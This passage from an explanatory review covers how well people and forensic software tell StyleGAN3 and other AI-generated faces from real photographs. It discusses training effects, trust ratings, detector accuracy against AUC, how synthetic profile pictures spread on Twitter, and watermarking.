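| Prolific controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% | 0.58 |

Different people took part in each task and training condition, in groups of 54 to 76. The untrained super-recognizers' scores did not differ reliably from chance in either task. The illusion that misled the controls did not affect them, but they still could not identify synthetic faces.

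### What training changed

Training took about five minutes. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged practice faces with feedback and looked at the flawed examples again.

The controls rose from 31 to 51 per cent with training, but their d' rose only to about zero. They no longer favoured synthetic faces, but they were now guessing. Trained super-recognizers performed clearly above chance. Gray and colleagues did not retest anyone later, so they could not establish how long the benefit lasts.

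Training improved d' by a similar amount in both groups. The researchers argue that super-recognizers would have gained less if they already looked for rendering flaws, so their advantage probably comes from something else. One possible source comes from an earlier study by James Dunn and colleagues, which tested 125 people, including 36 super-recognizers (Australian National University, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026). The super-recognizers did somewhat better than the others, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that they seemed to be responding to how unusually average the synthetic faces were. Ivory and Nightingale's null result complicates this explanation. They suggest that people may perceive averageness differently from the way software measures it, or that super-recognizers mistake some other cue for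 it.

Training can also make people distrust real photographs. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained 237 people by showing them typical flaws, real faces beside synthetic ones, or both. After one session, participants recognized 71.3 per cent of synthetic faces, up from 52.0 per cent, but their accuracy on real photographs fell from 64 to 59.2 per cent.

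A second session on flaws alone made people who had started out well even worse at recognising real photographs. Their accuracy on these fell from 75.8 per cent before training to 53.7 per cent afterwards. It fell much less among those who had also seen real faces during training. The researchers concluded that learners need examples of genuine faces as well as fakes.

### Whether StyleGAN3 faces are harder to spot

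Gray and colleagues noticed that their viewers did worse than people in earlier studies of StyleGAN2, and inferred that newer GANs make faces that are harder to detect. But the studies used different faces and viewers, and the race of the faces alone could account for much of the gap. Three quarters of Gray and colleagues' synthetic faces were White, compared with a quarter of Nightingale and Farid's. When Miller and colleagues tested only White StyleGAN2 faces, their viewers had a d' of −0.49, the same as the Prolific controls had with StyleGAN3. In Nightingale and Farid's data, d' for White faces was −0.59.

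Chen and colleagues showed faces from both generators to the same people and got the opposite result. Before any training, participants spotted roughly 68 per cent of StyleGAN3 faces and roughly 36 per cent of StyleGAN2 faces, a difference of 31.7 percentage points.

This comparison is not fair either, because the two sets went through different screening. The StyleGAN2 faces came from Nightingale and Farid's collection, which has no obvious flaws. For StyleGAN3, three of the researchers sorted 5,000 new images and kept about a tenth as high quality, but they deliberately ignored fine details such as pupils, hair texture and the alignment of teeth. Participants could magnify each picture 2.7 times, which would have helped them find flaws in those details.

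Untrained viewers spotted about 30 per cent of StyleGAN3 faces in one study and about 68 per cent in the other. Since both studies used the same generator, a difference that large must come from the choice of faces, the viewers or the task, and it could easily hide any effect of moving from StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3. A proper test would select faces from both generators by the same rule and show them to the same people. The engineering results give little reason to expect a difference between the generators, since StyleGAN3 did not improve FID on aligned faces.

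Neither Gray and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured trust, so no comparison is possible. The claim that people trust StyleGAN3 faces more than real ones is an extrapolation from StyleGAN2, though a plausible one for still portraits.

### Faces from newer generators

Faces from diffusion models have not always been harder to recognize as synthetic than those from GANs. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 photographs and 20 Adobe Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants classified 65.5 per cent of the faces correctly, with a d' of 0.85. They called about 74 per cent of the real faces real and about 43 per cent of the synthetic ones, so the synthetic faces were not hyperrealistic. They rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs, the reverse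 of what Miller and colleagues found with StyleGAN2.

The participants had studied labelled examples and done practice trials with feedback beforehand, and the faces were more racially mixed than those in Gray and colleagues' set, so this result does not show that Firefly is less convincing than StyleGAN3.

A better comparison comes from McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, who tested real, StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces together. In the first experiment, 169 people judged 96 faces and were right 58.4 per cent of the time, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. They found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. A new group then rated 96 faces for trustworthiness on the same seven-point scale that Nightingale and Farid had used:

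| Source of the faces | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.03 |
| StyleGAN2 | 4.36 |
| Adobe Firefly | 4.70 |

The gap between StyleGAN2 and real faces, 0.33 points, is almost identical to the 2022 result. This is good evidence that the effect holds with new raters, but weaker evidence about StyleGAN2 in general, because McGuire and colleagues took their faces from the 2022 collection.

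The gap in trust was twice as large for Firefly, even though people found its faces easier to recognize as synthetic. Mistaking a face for a real one therefore does not fully explain the trust, and McGuire has suggested that two different psychological mechanisms may be involved. The training pictures may also matter. Adobe trained Firefly on its stock images and openly licensed pictures, whereas the real faces came from Flickr. If stock portraits are generally more flattering than ordinary snapshots, part of the extra trust could come from the style of photography. Comparing Firefly faces with real stock portraits would test this.

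None of these faces belongs to a real person, so viewers cannot check them against memory. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to make pictures of people whom viewers already knew. The viewers still could not tell the synthetic images from photographs. Reproducing a particular person with StyleGAN3 takes extra steps.

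### From the laboratory to a profile picture

Researchers choose the faces they test, and removing flawed images makes a generator look better than its typical output. But Miller and colleagues point out that people who use synthetic faces for fraud also select them, so a screened set may resemble what appears online. The results therefore show how convincing a selected face can be, but provide little evidence of how often a generator produces such a face.

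Participants also knew that some of the faces in a recognition test were fake. Ivory and colleagues argue that this makes people more suspicious than in ordinary life, where they tend to assume that a face is genuine. Detection rates outside the laboratory could therefore be lower. The same expectation produces false alarms. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which every picture was an authentic photograph, yet most participants confidently labelled many of them as fake.

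The experiments also used large pictures. Chen and colleagues displayed theirs at 1024 × 1024 pixels, far bigger than a typical profile picture. A small image would hide many of the flaws that training teaches people to look for. None of these face experiments used moving portraits, where StyleGAN3's main improvement would show.

The trust ratings are furthest from real behaviour. A participant who gives a face 5 instead of 4 risks nothing, and sees no name, message or request for money. A 2024 experiment by Margie Ruffin and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, came somewhat closer by putting synthetic faces on social media profiles. Participants then judged false claims from those profiles to be more accurate. But they were still only judging statements, and a gap of a third of a point on a seven-point scale does not show whether anyone would accept a stranger's friend request or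 send them money.

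## Tests of software: can detectors recognise StyleGAN3 images?

Before Nvidia published StyleGAN3's code, it gave forensic researchers images made by the generator so that they could test their detection software. The researchers were taking part in Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a programme for analysing manipulated media funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### The test before release

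Nvidia supplied StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 previously unreleased real photographs from the FFHQ collection, according to Luebke's post on the company's blog, *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*. The test also covered animal faces and faces in art. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2022) report in *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* that participants could train on anything except StyleGAN3 images and the real images in the test.

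The ban on training with StyleGAN3 images made the task much harder. Once a generator is public, researchers can make as many labelled images as they like and train a detector on the traces in those images. A detector not trained on a generator's images relies on traces learned from older generators, and those traces may be weaker or absent in the new images. Testing on an unseen generator is also more useful, because new generators appear all the time.

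Luebke reports two results. A detector called GAN-Scanner identified StyleGAN3 images with up to 95 per cent accuracy, and one from the university Politecnico di Milano had an AUC of 0.999. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a detector ranks images. The detector gives each image a score, higher if the image is more likely to be synthetic, and

AUC = P(score of a random synthetic image > score of a random real image)

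A value of 1.0 means that every synthetic image scores higher than every real one, and 0.5 is chance.

Nvidia picked out the best results. The Milan detector ranked first in the test, while Kitware (2021), a software company, reported an AUC of 0.92 for its own entry. Yacoob, GAN-Scanner's developer, also gives lower figures than Nvidia does. *GAN-Scanner* lists two versions of the software. One recognised 60.1 per cent of StyleGAN3 faces and 92.7 per cent of the unreleased photographs, and the other recognised 82.8 and 86.7 per cent. Yacoob describes the detector from early 2021 and mentions later improvements, so Nvidia's 95 per cent figure may come from a newer version.

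### A high AUC with poor accuracy

AUC does not depend on where the detector draws the line between "real" and "synthetic", but accuracy does. The difference was large when Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, trained four detectors only on images from ProGAN, an older Nvidia generator, and tested them on others. These are the results for StyleGAN3:

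| Detector design | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency analysis | 33.8% | 0.044 |
| Small patches | 50.0% | 0.918 |
| Standard image network | 58.3% | 0.951 |
| Same network, keeping full resolution in its first layer | 91.2% | 0.995 |

The patch detector ranked the images well, but its cut-off was wrong, so its accuracy was no better than chance. A few example images can correct this. In a harder version of the test, Corvi and colleagues combined two detectors and reset the cut-off using two real and two synthetic images from each generator. Accuracy on StyleGAN3 rose from 55.4 to 85.5 per cent, while AUC stayed at 0.939.

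The frequency detector did far worse than chance. Given one StyleGAN3 image and one photograph, it scored the photograph as more likely to be synthetic about 96 per cent of the time. Like the untrained viewers in Gray and colleagues' experiment, it picked up a real difference between the two kinds of image but tended to label them the wrong way round. A likely reason is that it had learned to detect ProGAN's upsampling traces, which StyleGAN3's stronger filters suppress.

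### What detectors measure

Many detectors rely on correlations among pixels that are too faint to see. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, exposed them by smoothing each image with a denoising filter and subtracting the result from the original. This removes most of the visible scene and leaves a "noise residual". They then measured how strongly pixels a fixed distance apart resemble each other:

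R(Δm, Δn) = ⟨x(m, n) · x(m + Δm, n + Δn)⟩

Here x(m, n) is the value at column m and row n, Δm and Δn are the distances across and down, and the angle brackets mean an average over the image. The researchers averaged R over 1,000 images from each generator, so that chance patterns faded and any pattern common to all the images remained.

If a generator leaves a pattern that repeats every four pixels, R peaks at distances of 4, 8, 12 and so on, and the frequency spectrum has peaks at multiples of one quarter of a cycle per pixel. Corvi and colleagues found these peaks in two diffusion models that enlarge their compressed images fourfold. A third model, which enlarges them eightfold, had peaks at multiples of one eighth.

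Other detectors check the face for irregular pupils, eyes of different colours or mismatched reflections. These faults are easy to explain, but newer generators make fewer of them.

Software can also test whether a known network could have produced a picture by searching for the latent code whose image comes closest to it. A near-perfect match suggests that the network made the picture, because real faces are harder to reproduce exactly. DARPA's *Analytic Catalog* (2024) lists a detector that shows the closest StyleGAN2 image next to the suspect picture so that a person can compare them. GAN-Scanner also searches StyleGAN2's latent codes, which may be why it recognised at least 96 per cent of two sets of images from StyleGAN2's latent space but far fewer from StyleGAN3.

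### Why a matching average can leave traces

Karras and colleagues compared the average frequency spectrum of 70,000 FFHQ photographs with that of 70,000 StyleGAN3-T images and found a close match. The two other generators they tested, SWAGAN and CIPS, matched less well. They did not include StyleGAN2, so the comparison does not show that removing aliasing produced the match. Corvi and colleagues later measured how spectral power varies with direction and found that StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 both matched real images better than other generators did.

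The FFHQ photographs may be part of the reason. They were resized, which weakens their high frequencies and, as Corvi and colleagues point out, makes their spectra hard to tell from those of some synthetic images.

Even a perfect match would not make the images undetectable, because an average can hide differences between individual images. Suppose every photograph has a power of 1 at some frequency, while half of the synthetic images have 0.5 and the other half 1.5. Both averages are 1, but a detector measuring each image separately could tell the two sets apart perfectly. A power spectrum also shows how strong each frequency is but not how the waves line up, so it misses much of an image's structure. A trace can also be too faint to stand out in the spectrum of the whole picture but still be visible in the noise residual.

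Corvi and colleagues concluded that every generator they examined left artefacts. Some of StyleGAN3's may be visible. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which introduced a rival generator, reports banding in nearly every picture on Nvidia's curated list of StyleGAN3 samples and describes it as quite noticeable in the skin. The inspection was informal and done by competitors, who did not find the same bands in StyleGAN2 images.

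### How the Milan detector works

Mandelli and colleagues trained five networks of the same kind on sets of images that differed in subject, generator or compression, so that each network would learn somewhat different traces. They called these sets "orthogonal".

The detector cuts about 200 patches from an image, each 128 × 128 pixels. Every network gives each patch a score, negative for real and positive for synthetic, and then scores the whole image:

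- if all the patch scores are negative, the image gets the lowest one;
- otherwise, it gets the highest one.

A single suspicious patch is therefore enough for a network to label the image synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues chose this rule because the training data can include plenty of real photographs but no images from generators that do not yet exist. The rule catches more synthetic images but also causes a few false alarms. The final score is the average of the five networks' scores.

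These are the AUC scores for images from StyleGAN3-T:

| Training images | Human faces | Animal faces | Faces in art |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three subjects | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9896 |
| All three subjects, compressed differently | 0.9997 | 0.9954 | 0.9347 |
| Animal faces only | 0.9994 | 0.9996 | 0.9834 |
| Faces in art and animal faces | 0.9988 | 0.9986 | 0.9991 |
| Human faces only | 0.9995 | 0.5858 | 0.7322 |
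| All five networks combined | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9964 |

The network trained only on animal pictures to detect synthetic images separated real human faces from synthetic ones almost perfectly. It cannot have relied on what a human face should look like, so it must have used finer traces that StyleGAN3 leaves in both kinds of picture. This explains how software can detect synthetic faces that people miss. Viewers judge the whole face and tend to take good proportions as a sign of a real person, whereas each patch the detector examines covers only one sixty-fourth of a 1024 × 1024 portrait, too little to show the proportions.

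The detector had not been trained on StyleGAN3 images, but its training data included StyleGAN2 images and real pictures from the same three collections as the test. The result shows that a detector can recognise images from a generator closely related to those it was trained on, which is easier than recognising images from an unrelated design.

### Detection of newer generators

In *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023), Hany Farid and researchers at LinkedIn trained a detector on images from six generators, including StyleGAN3. They set its cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of real faces. It caught 99.9 per cent of new StyleGAN3 faces. It caught 84.5 per cent overall of faces from generators outside its training set, ranging from 99.5 per cent for EG3D, a three-dimensional relative of StyleGAN, to 19.4 per cent for the text-to-image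 service Midjourney.

Recent detectors score well on older collections. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.93 per cent on a 2023 benchmark that includes the first StyleGAN, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. That is still about one error in twenty, even though these generators are several years old.

Detectors still struggle most with images from generators they were not trained on. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes this to training sets that cover too little of what generators can produce. It proposes steering a generator towards images that are hard for the current detector to classify, then adding them to the training set. Across seven benchmarks, this method beat a recent leading one by an average of 4.6 per cent.

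Many developers now start from large vision models instead of training a detector from scratch. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) reports that the top two entries in a 2026 deepfake detection challenge both adapted DINOv3, a network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled images.

Accuracy also falls on images altered after generation, and many standard tests use only clean generator output, as *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out.

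### Synthetic faces on social media

The largest count of synthetic profile pictures concerns StyleGAN2, not StyleGAN3. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from accounts that posted on Twitter between 7 and 15 March 2023. Their detector classified 7,723 of them (0.052 per cent) as synthetic. They had trained it on faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which uses StyleGAN2. They expected this site to be the most common source, but could not estimate how many accounts used other generators.

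Synthetic pictures are so rare that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly real ones. Among a million profile pictures, about 520 would be synthetic. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of real pictures would flag about 5,000 of them, so more than nine in ten flagged pictures would be real. Ricker and colleagues set a much stricter cut-off. From pictures they labelled by hand, they estimated that only 1.4 per cent of flagged pictures were real and that the detector missed about 3 per cent of synthetic ones. The estimate of missed pictures could be too low because they used the detector's scores to choose which pictures to label. However, the detector missed a similar share, 2.75 per cent, of 1,420 synthetic pictures collected by other researchers.

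Those 1,420 pictures came from Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. They searched for faces whose eyes were in the position typical of GAN portraits and checked the candidates manually. They estimated that at least 0.021 to 0.044 per cent of active Twitter accounts used GAN faces, or around 10,000 of the accounts active each day. The method works because the training photographs are all aligned the same way. When the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* averaged 400 StyleGAN2 faces, the eyes stayed almost perfectly sharp, while an average of 400 LinkedIn photos had no distinct features. Eye position does not show which version of StyleGAN made a face.

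Many of the accounts Ricker and colleagues found belonged to organised networks. Just over half were created in 2023, compared with 6 per cent of accounts with real pictures, and 1,996 had exactly 106 followers. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52 per cent of the accounts, compared with 5 per cent of a comparison group. Among 1,000 that were still active, 36 per cent posted about politics and 33 per cent about finance, mostly cryptocurrencies.

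These counts do not show whether the faces helped to deceive anyone. An experiment by Mink and colleagues, cited by Ricker and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It tested whether people would accept connection requests from LinkedIn profiles with generated faces or text. Even among participants who knew that some accounts were fake, the acceptance rate was 43 per cent.

### Watermarks and the release of code

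In their 2022 paper, Nightingale and Farid urged developers to build robust watermarks into image generators and to reconsider releasing code without restriction. They saw wide access as the greatest threat. By then, Nvidia had released StyleGAN3's code openly.

Evidence from Twitter lends some support to Nightingale and Farid's concern, since the synthetic faces that Ricker and colleagues looked for came from a website that anyone could use. But open release also helps detection. The LinkedIn team generated 10,000 StyleGAN3 faces for training and testing, which it could not have done without access to the generator. Edward Delp of Purdue University, who led one of the SemaFor teams, said that early access had allowed his group to build better detectors. However, the websites where the images appear may not use those detectors.

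Karras and colleagues acknowledged that removing texture sticking could make fake videos more convincing, and proposed watermarking generators and having large social media sites check whether images are authentic. One watermarking method adds the same invisible pattern to every training photograph, so the generator learns to reproduce it in every image it makes. Such a mark identifies only images from generators whose makers chose to include it.

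Detector developers also have to decide how much to release. Mandelli and colleagues published their code, as did Kitware. Yacoob offers GAN-Scanner only to organisations that handle images in the public interest, and refuses individual researchers and students.
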